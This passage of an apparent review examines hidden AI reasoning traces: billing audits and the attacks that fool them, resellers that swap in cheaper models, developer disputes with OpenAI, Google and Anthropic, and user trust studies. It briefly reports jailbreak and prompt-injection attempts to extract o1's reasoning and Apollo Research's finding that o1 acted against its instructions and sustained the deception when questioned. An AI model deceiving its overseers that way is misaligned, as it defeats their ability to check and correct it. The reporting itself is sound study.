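| CoIn | It checks whether reasoning looks relevant, not whether the model wrote it for this request | 1,469% |
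| PALACE | The provider controls the answer and the training sample | 247% |
| *Auditing Pay-Per-Token* | Small undercounts can mask large overcounts | 50.85% |

At the rate in the first row, an accurate $100 charge for reasoning would become about $1,569. These were the most successful attacks, and the researchers ran them on public datasets, not on any company's bills.

One partial fix for CoIn is to have the auditor choose the scoring network only after the provider has committed to a trace. This cut the share of fabricated blocks that passed from 73% to at most 28%. The provider could still submit false reasoning and hope it passes.

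Hoque and colleagues recommend measuring the token count directly instead. Secure hardware could do this and sign a receipt that the provider can't alter. This would stop a provider from billing "unhappy" as two tokens when the model produced it as one, but it wouldn't be enough for hidden reasoning, since the provider could feed the counter text that the model never wrote. The receipt would also have to prove that the tokens came from the model's work on that request.

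In *Where Did My Tokens Go?* (2026), Du, Feng and colleagues present a prototype called TokenProv that tries to do this. It covers cases in which an agent makes many calls through a middleman, called a broker:

- The customer signs a policy that sets out which models the agent may use and how much it may spend.
- The agent software, the broker and the provider sign a record each time they hand over a call.
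- The provider's receipt states the usage, with reasoning tokens as a separate category.
- The auditor matches each call that the provider accepted with exactly one receipt, then recalculates the bill.

The matching reveals when a broker bills one genuine call twice and leaves out another, even though every receipt on the bill is valid. The provider shows that the counts are true by either running the model in secure hardware or committing to evidence from which it can later produce a cryptographic proof.

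With signed receipts, TokenProv kept 94.4–107.4% of normal throughput across five models and added 54–66 milliseconds of processing per request. The auditor rejected all 1,600 attempted attacks. The speed figures don't include the overhead of proving the counts. A signature alone shows who reported a number, not whether it's right. The agent software, the broker and the provider would all have to take part.

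Cooperation is needed for more than billing. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) assesses twenty ways to monitor, verify or control AI models while they run. It finds that fifteen already have a technical basis in commercial products, but that this readiness depends on the deployer's cooperation.

### Which model did the reasoning?

Even with a correct token count, customers can be overcharged if a cheaper model wrote the tokens. Researchers have mostly studied this problem at resellers, which can send a request for an expensive model to a weaker one and keep the difference in price.

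Lin and colleagues tested ten commercial gateways with math, science, current events and geography questions. Their tool, GateScope, compares features such as answer accuracy, number of steps and formatting with each model's usual behavior. They found that some gateways had silently substituted other models.

*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined unofficial services that sell access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini, often in countries where the official APIs aren't available. The researchers tested 24 endpoints, each offering one model through one of three services. Eleven failed the identity test, and three more differed substantially from the official model. On a set of medical questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% through Google's API but about 37% through each of the three services. The researchers caution that identity tests are probabilistic and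 that a failure doesn't establish intent.

A determined reseller could also fool the test. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026), which proposes a way to estimate how much of a customer's traffic goes to a substitute model, cites work showing that a weaker model can learn to imitate a stronger one's fingerprint.

These tests examine the text that comes back, so they may miss a change in the model doing the hidden reasoning. A reseller could have a cheap model do the reasoning and the advertised model write the answer, and the answer might still pass. The tests also use the developer's own API as the reference, so they can't show whether OpenAI or Google itself runs the model a customer asked for. This matters because US security agencies have suggested secretly moving suspected imitators to weaker models.

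### Evidence of overcharging

None of these studies shows that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google has overcharged for hidden reasoning. That is only weak evidence that their counts are accurate, because outsiders would find an overcount very hard to detect.

There is more evidence against resellers. Lin and colleagues found gateways whose charges differed from their announced prices. *The More It Says, the More You Pay* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit of commercial gateways in which bills were off by up to 62.8%.

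Chen and colleagues studied how a provider could overcharge customers without misreporting the number of tokens. The provider can secretly make the model write more, for example by adding an instruction to the customer's request, and then bill accurately for the extra tokens. On four open-weight models, each of their five methods made visible answers at least ten times longer on average, usually with little loss of accuracy.

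To detect padding, the audit asked each service 20 questions, then repeated them with a request for a longer answer. A normal service should write noticeably more the second time, while one that already pads its answers has less room to lengthen them. The audit flagged 7 of 15 third-party services that sold access to GPT models.

The researchers say this doesn't prove misconduct. Six of the seven flagged services only just reached the threshold. All seven were selling GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.6 models, while the four that sold the older GPT-4o-mini scored zero, so newer models may just respond less to a request for length. The published results include no test of OpenAI's own API that could rule this out. The method also assumes that customers can see every output token they pay for, so it wasn't designed for hidden reasoning.

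None of the studies reports that a commercial provider has adopted an audit scheme. Sun and colleagues suggest that a provider could run CoIn voluntarily to show that it bills honestly while keeping its traces hidden. Given Hoque and colleagues' attacks, passing that audit would do little to reassure a skeptical customer.

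## How have developers, users and evaluators judged these choices?

Developers have protested when companies hid more of their models' reasoning, but the companies have mostly kept the changes. Developers' complaints that this makes debugging harder are specific and hard to dismiss. The most serious accusation, that Anthropic hid Claude's thinking so that customers wouldn't notice it thinking less, remains unproven. Experiments with ordinary readers partly support the companies, because people who see a model's reasoning tend to trust the model more without getting much better at catching its mistakes.

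### OpenAI's warnings to o1 users

Willison, who builds software on language models, objected on the day OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024. He wrote that hiding key details of how a model had handled a complex prompt felt like a big step backwards. OpenAI initially limited API access to accounts that had spent at least $1,000, so the first developers affected were already good customers. It suggested allowing about 25,000 reasoning tokens for prompts that suited the model.

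Other users tried to extract the trace with jailbreaks or prompt injection (instructions slipped into the text a model reads), according to 80 Level's *OpenAI Threatens People Who Try to Probe New ChatGPT Models*. OpenAI emailed some of them, told them to "halt this activity" and threatened to take away their access to "GPT-4o with Reasoning", its internal name for o1. Marco Figueroa of Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, received one of the emails and complained on Twitter.

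Landymore's *OpenAI Threatening to Ban Users for Asking Strawberry About Its Reasoning* presents the threats as a response to questions about how o1, code-named "Strawberry", thinks. Punishing people for such questions would be harsher than punishing them for breaking through safeguards. OpenAI did send the warnings, but outsiders can't tell how innocent a prompt could be and still trigger one, because only OpenAI knows what its systems flagged.

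OpenAI had already published its reasons for hiding the reasoning trace and stood by them, but five months later, under pressure from DeepSeek, it gave ChatGPT users a fuller summary.

A later critic, Goedecke, accepted the secrecy but objected to how OpenAI promoted its Responses API. In *The whole point of OpenAI's Responses API*, he explains that developers using OpenAI's older chat interface can't carry the hidden reasoning from one request to the next, so GPT-5 looks weaker there than in ChatGPT. The Responses API fixes this by keeping the reasoning on OpenAI's servers. He thinks that is the main reason the API exists, and calls it "a bit underhanded" for OpenAI to promote the API as simpler and more flexible.

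The technical part of Goedecke's argument is sound, though his footnote mentions the encrypted copy as an alternative. He inferred the motive, and the Responses API has other features, such as built-in tools. He also praised Anthropic for returning Claude's reasoning word for word, but this was no longer true of long traces from the Claude 4 models.

### The protest over Gemini's raw thoughts

Google's switch from raw thoughts to summaries in May 2025 drew a larger protest because people had come to rely on the raw thoughts in their work. In *Massive Regression*, a thread on Google's developer forum, Ji_LingXuan called the change "a fundamental downgrade" and asked for an explanation, in a post that received 107 likes. A Google employee replied that summaries had replaced raw thoughts in AI Studio that day and asked what people had used the raw thoughts for. The question annoyed several participants,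 who thought Google should have asked before making the change.

VentureBeat's *Google's Gemini transparency cut leaves enterprise developers debugging blind* attributes the longest reply from Google to Logan Kilpatrick, a senior product manager at Google DeepMind. He accepted that some uses required raw thoughts and wrote that restoring them in AI Studio was "something we can explore". He also pointed out that the API hadn't returned raw thoughts for months, so summaries gave API developers more than they had been getting. He considered summaries a real improvement in the consumer app because very few people read the thoughts.

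Some participants also believed that Gemini's answers had become worse. Kilpatrick replied in *Massive Regression* that the summary was "purely cosmetic", since the system writes it after the reasoning and the model still works from its full thoughts. In the same reply he acknowledged many reports that the version of Gemini 2.5 Pro released on May 6 did worse than its predecessor on some tasks. The decline people noticed may therefore have been real but caused by the new version rather than the summaries. The thread contains no before-and-after test that could settle this.

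Other Google staff conceded that the current summaries lacked "the depth and nuance you need", particularly for debugging, and promised developers early notice of future changes. Neither reply committed Google to bringing back the raw thoughts, and its API still doesn't return them.

### Hidden thinking in Claude Code

The 2026 dispute over Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, mixed two complaints, that customers could no longer see Claude's thinking and that Claude was thinking less. Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD, posted a long analysis on GitHub, where Anthropic collects bug reports for the tool. PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'* identified the anonymous-looking account as hers from a LinkedIn post.

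Laurenzo's team had an automatic check that stepped in when Claude gave up early, dodged responsibility or asked for unnecessary permission. According to TechRadar's *Claude cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering tasks*, the check caught no violations in early March and about ten a day afterwards. Laurenzo also found that Claude had gone from researching a problem first to editing first, and that the decline correlated strongly with the introduction of hidden thinking.

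Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied on GitHub and posted the same reply on Hacker News as bcherny. He said the setting Laurenzo blamed, `redact-thinking-2026-02-12`, only hid the thinking on the screen. (Despite its name, the setting is unrelated to Anthropic's redacted blocks.) According to Cherny, it saved the time needed to write summaries, most people didn't look at the thinking, and users could bring the summaries back with a line in the settings file. He added that logs saved while the setting was on would contain no readable thinking, which had probably distorted the analysis.

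He did acknowledge two changes that affected how much Claude thought. On April 23, in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Anthropic blamed three changes for the decline, one of which Cherny had already named. The table combines these accounts with rollout dates from Laurenzo's post, as reported by VibeCodeHQ, a small blog.

| Date in 2026 | Change | Effect, according to Anthropic | Undone |
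|---|---|---|---|
| February 9 | Claude decides for itself how long to think | Usually better than a fixed budget | No, but users could switch it off |
| March 3 or 4 | Default effort lowered from high to medium | Slightly less intelligent, much faster; "the wrong tradeoff" | April 7 |
| March 5–12 | Thinking hidden on the screen | None on the thinking itself | No, but users could turn summaries on |
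| March 26 | A bug kept deleting Claude's earlier thinking in sessions that had once been idle for an hour | Forgetful, repetitive, odd choices of tool | April 10 |
| April 16 | An instruction limited text between tool calls to 25 words | A 3% drop in one evaluation | April 20 |

Anthropic's explanation confirmed that customers had noticed a real problem. Willison (2026) agreed, and added that the models themselves weren't at fault. Anthropic had taken weeks to confirm the problem, and Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*, quotes users who felt the company had "gaslit" them. Some had canceled their subscriptions.

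A Hacker News user who claimed to have written the analysis in Laurenzo's post alleged that Anthropic had begun to vary the amount of Claude's thinking with server load, had cut it to about a tenth of its earlier level, and had hidden the text "so no one could notice". VibeCodeHQ reports that Laurenzo found the least thinking at 5 p.m. and 7 p.m. Pacific time, when American internet use peaks, and took this as a sign of rationing.

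According to the analysis, thinking had already fallen by about 67% in late February, before the text began to disappear, so hiding the text can't have caused that drop. Anthropic could still have hidden the text afterwards to conceal a cut, but it announced the lower default effort in a dialog box inside the product, which makes that explanation less likely.

The analysis also has weaknesses. Claude wrote it from its own session logs, as one commenter noticed, and there was no readable thinking to measure for part of the period it covers. The code-quality figures in Nolan's article conflict. Dave Kennedy, who runs the security company TrustedSec, measured a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code. Veracode, which tests software for vulnerabilities, found them at nearly the same rate in tasks done by Opus 4.7 (52%) and the much older Opus 4.1 (51%).

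Anthropic's account doesn't fully explain the reported problem. The report's author claimed to have seen shallow thinking with effort set to maximum and Claude's ability to choose how long to think turned off. If those settings were on throughout March, neither of the first two changes in the table explains the problem, and the bug and the word limit came too late to explain how it began. In that case, either the measurement was wrong or something else was happening. Anthropic denies that it ever deliberately degrades its models, and told Nolan that demand had strained its infrastructure. Customers who can't read the thinking have no good way to tell which explanation is right.

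Hidden thinking may also have made a real bug harder to find, though less directly than the critics supposed. Anthropic writes that an unrelated change in how it displayed thinking "suppressed" the deletion bug in most command-line sessions, so its staff missed it even when testing the public version. They took more than a week to discover and confirm the cause.

### What developers and users lost

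The most common complaint in all three disputes is about debugging. Participants in the Gemini thread described finding the exact sentence of reasoning in which the model misread their request, then rewriting the request to prevent the misreading. One said the summaries amounted to "I am thinking…". A summary that kept the model's interpretation of the task would meet much of this need, and Google's staff accepted that their summaries didn't.

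People also used the trace to design better prompts. One Gemini user checked it to see whether the model was following a long list of standing instructions. Another read it to decide which parts of a conversation to keep, since thousands of tokens of failed attempts can distract a model in its next reply. Several users valued the trace's bluntness. Gemini might note in its thoughts that the user was wrong, decide to be polite about it, and leave the criticism out of its answer. Even a careful summarizer could drop a remark like that as irrelevant to the task.

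In 2024, and again in the Gemini thread, people complained about paying for text they couldn't see. One participant in the thread wrote that hiding the thoughts removed all accountability for the token count. That criticism is fair, though raw text alone wouldn't let customers verify every count.

Critics distrusted the companies' motives in all three disputes, and the companies' explanations haven't helped. Participants in the Gemini thread and on Hacker News guessed that the real purpose was to stop rivals from training on the text. Neither Kilpatrick's long reply nor Cherny's mentioned this practice, known as distillation, although Google and Anthropic both treat it as a serious threat elsewhere. A company can hide thinking both to save time and to keep it from rivals, but giving only the reason customers will like invites them to suspect other motives.

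The objection that has grown most since 2024 is that hidden reasoning makes working agents harder to oversee, because agents now act for long periods without a person approving each step. One Hacker News user reads Claude's thinking as it appears and stops Claude when it heads in the wrong direction. Another runs a program that watches the thinking for particular words. When "pragmatic" appears, the program interrupts Claude and tells it to do the correct fix instead. This check would fail without anyone noticing if a summarizer replaced "pragmatic" with "practical", and it would not work at all if the thinking field were empty.

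Companies may also need a record to review an agent's work afterwards. In *The text in Claude Code’s “Extended Thinking” output is not authentic*, McCanna looked for Claude's reasoning in his own session logs and found a 600-character signature but no text. He warns developers not to promise anyone an audit trail from these logs. Developers can still log what they gave the agent, what it wrote and what it did, which will matter more than its reasoning in many investigations, but those records wouldn't show why an agent deleted a file.

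### The case for hiding it

Some developers never wanted to see the reasoning trace. One guessed on Hacker News that most people use Claude Code for small fixes to web pages and prefer quick replies. Others doubted that the thinking was worth reading, because they had seen Claude write confused nonsense there and then do the right thing. People used to intervening would have stopped it needlessly.

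Long waits without updates are a bigger problem for a product's users than missing detail. In the forum thread *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, a developer complained mainly that, without a summary, people waited for minutes in front of a generic loading message. A short summary solved that problem, perhaps better than the full trace would have.

Kilpatrick and Cherny both argued that few people read the text, but neither published a figure. The claim is plausible for a consumer app. For a tool sold to programmers, the number of readers depends partly on what the tool shows by default, since people rarely change settings. Most Claude Code users left the effort setting on medium even after Anthropic added notices and a selector to make the choice obvious, yet customers then told the company they'd prefer high as the default. So low use of a hidden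 display is weak evidence that people don't want it.

Subbarao Kambhampati, the computer scientist whose group ran the trust experiment with engineering exam questions, doubts that most users could make sense of raw traces. He told VentureBeat that DeepSeek-R1 produced 30 pages of "pseudo-English" while solving a simple planning problem, and offered the cynical theory that OpenAI hid o1's reasoning because people would have noticed how incoherent it was. He compares a summary to the clearest explanation a teacher can give students after solving a problem with many false starts. Such an explanation, however, may reveal little about how the teacher found the solution.

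*Massive Regression* is evidence that skilled users could understand Gemini's traces, at least well enough to improve their prompts. Neither this protest thread nor Kambhampati's example is typical, because people who join such a thread are those who cared most about the feature, and his example comes from one model on a kind of problem it finds hard.

### Does visible reasoning help readers catch errors?

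Complaints show what experienced developers miss when reasoning is hidden, but not whether reading a model's reasoning helps most people judge it. Researchers have tested this mainly by giving people answers of known quality with different amounts of reasoning attached.

In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 people one moral situation, described by an image and a short text, with a model's written reasoning and its verdict on whether someone's behavior was acceptable. Some participants saw sound reasoning. For the others, the researchers had removed a necessary step, inserted a contradiction or added an invented detail. Participants then said whether the reasoning contained an error and rated, from 1 to 7, how far they agreed with the verdict and how far they would trust the system.

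| Reasoning | Readers who reported an error | Agreement | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

Readers caught most contradictions and inventions, but only 39.4% reported an error when something was omitted. Some of them were probably guessing, since 15.5% reported an error where there was none. Confident wording ("clearly", "without doubt") lowered the odds that a reader would report an error by roughly 40% compared with neutral wording, but hardly changed agreement or trust.

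These results are worrying for reasoning summaries, which leave things out by design and may also remove the model's doubts. A summary that did both would contain omissions, the flaw readers miss most, and have the confident tone that makes them less alert. However, Park and colleagues didn't test providers' summaries, and moral judgments can't be checked against a set of correct answers. Programmers who can run the code have a better way to check it than the tone of the explanation.

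Seeing a model's reasoning may also lead readers to trust it more than they should when they know something it doesn't. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers told participants that the AI lacked information about a crucial feature, personality fit. Participants who saw only the AI's recommendation agreed with it 77.3% of the time in their final decision. With brief reasoning the figure rose to 81.3%, and with extensive reasoning to 81.7%. Brief and extensive reasoning had nearly the same effect, so replacing a long trace with a short summary wouldn't have prevented the increase.

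Palod and colleagues found a further sign that people respond to how convincing reasoning feels. After each exam answer, they asked participants whether the text had helped them understand how the model reached it.

| Text shown | Participant's view | Share of responses | Answers accepted as right | Judgments that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full trace | Helpful | 56.5% | 86.7% | 55.8% |
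| Full trace | Not helpful | 43.5% | 35.6% | 66.7% |
| Summary | Helpful | 64.0% | 77.3% | 57.0% |
| Summary | Not helpful | 36.0% | 25.0% | 58.3% |

Only half of the answers were right, but people who found a trace helpful accepted nearly nine in ten. They also judged the answers less accurately than people who found the trace unhelpful. A confusing trace may therefore be a useful warning, because such traces often preceded wrong answers. A summarizer that rewrote the trace clearly would remove that warning.

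Accuracy also varied with what readers already knew. Among participants who thought they could solve a problem given time, 61.7% of judgments were correct with the full trace, 51.8% with the summary and 47.4% with the answer alone. Participants who said they already knew the answer did about as well with the answer alone (80.0%) as with the summary (79.2%), and worse with the trace (63.6%). The groups were small, so these differences could be due to chance, but they fit the disputes, in which the people who most wanted the trace were developers who partly knew what the model should have done.

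A better display of the reasoning might serve readers more than either the raw text or a summary. *Interactive Reasoning* (2025) tested HIPPO, a tool that lets people inspect and edit a model's chain of reasoning, and its users felt more in control. *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) proposes that models write their reasoning in self-contained steps. A reader can click on a step to see which others it depends on, or mark a step as wrong and have the model redo the answer while keeping the sound steps. The paper argues that long, unstructured traces force people to organize the text and judge it at the same time. But feeling more in control doesn't necessarily mean catching more errors, and a structured explanation written for the reader may be no more faithful to the model's work than a summary.

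Measuring whether people understand a trace is difficult. *ReTrace* (2025) tests visual displays of traces by having participants find the step at which the model became confident, estimate how much of its reasoning went into checking, and point out redundant steps. Someone with only a provider's summary usually couldn't do any of this, however well designed the display.

### Access for outside evaluators

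Evaluators who test models for dangerous abilities or deception have more use for a trace than most customers and are trained to read it skeptically, but their access has varied. Apollo Research tested o1 for deception in 2024 without seeing its hidden trace. The researchers could see when o1 acted against its instructions, but when they questioned it afterwards, it kept up the deception in more than 85% of its answers. The trace might have shown whether it had planned the deception from the start.

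METR, a nonprofit that measures how well AI models work on their own, had access to GPT-5's reasoning traces when it evaluated the model in 2025. This let its staff look for signs that the model knew it was being tested, which can make good behavior in a test misleading.

Access of this kind depends largely on what each company agrees to. The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025), which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, is a partial step toward a common rule. Under the code, companies should give independent evaluators free access to the most capable versions of models that could pose the most serious risks, including the chain of thought where available. The code has no provision for showing the reasoning to ordinary customers, so it doesn't address the complaints about debugging.

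### Proposals for wider access

The simplest proposal, from people who protested in 2025, was a switch that would show the raw trace to anyone who turned it on. VentureBeat suggested a similar "developer mode". Either would immediately let developers use the trace for debugging and prompt design again, but it would also expose the text to rivals, who can open developer accounts too. Kilpatrick himself expected raw thoughts to become a critical requirement as models do more inside their reasoning and developers need to trace what happened.

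Companies could instead give reasoning traces to vetted researchers on the terms Toner has suggested for auditors, so that someone independent could measure whether the summaries are faithful. The company would still decide who qualified unless a regulator did, and developers trying to debug their own programs would not benefit directly.

Releasing the traces of older models is a compromise between the two. Rivals gain less from a model they have already overtaken, and xAI has made a similar distinction between its weaker and stronger Grok models. Outsiders could, for the first time, compare an older model's summaries with its traces without relying on the company or a security flaw. Companies would have to filter the traces first, because an old trace can still contain instructions for a weapon. The results might also not apply to newer models with newer summarizers.

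Deleting traces after use would address a different worry, the private information left in stored reasoning. It would also make the other proposals harder to carry out, and the Claude Code dispute shows two of its drawbacks. Claude became forgetful when a bug deleted its earlier thinking during a task, so a provider couldn't safely delete the trace until the work was finished. Deletion would also destroy evidence. The analysis in Laurenzo's post could compare Claude's behavior before and after March only because its author had kept old logs. By the author's account, Claude Code deletes its logs after 20 days by default, so most other users could rely only on memory.

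| Proposal | Who could read the trace | Complaint it would address | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| A switch for developers | Any customer | Debugging, prompt design, oversight of agents | Rivals could train on the text |
| Access for vetted researchers | People the company or a regulator approves | Distrust of summaries and motives | No direct help to developers |
| Opening older models' traces | Anyone, after filtering | Doubts about whether summaries are faithful | May not apply to current models |
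| Deletion after use | Nobody | Private information in stored reasoning | No record if something goes wrong |
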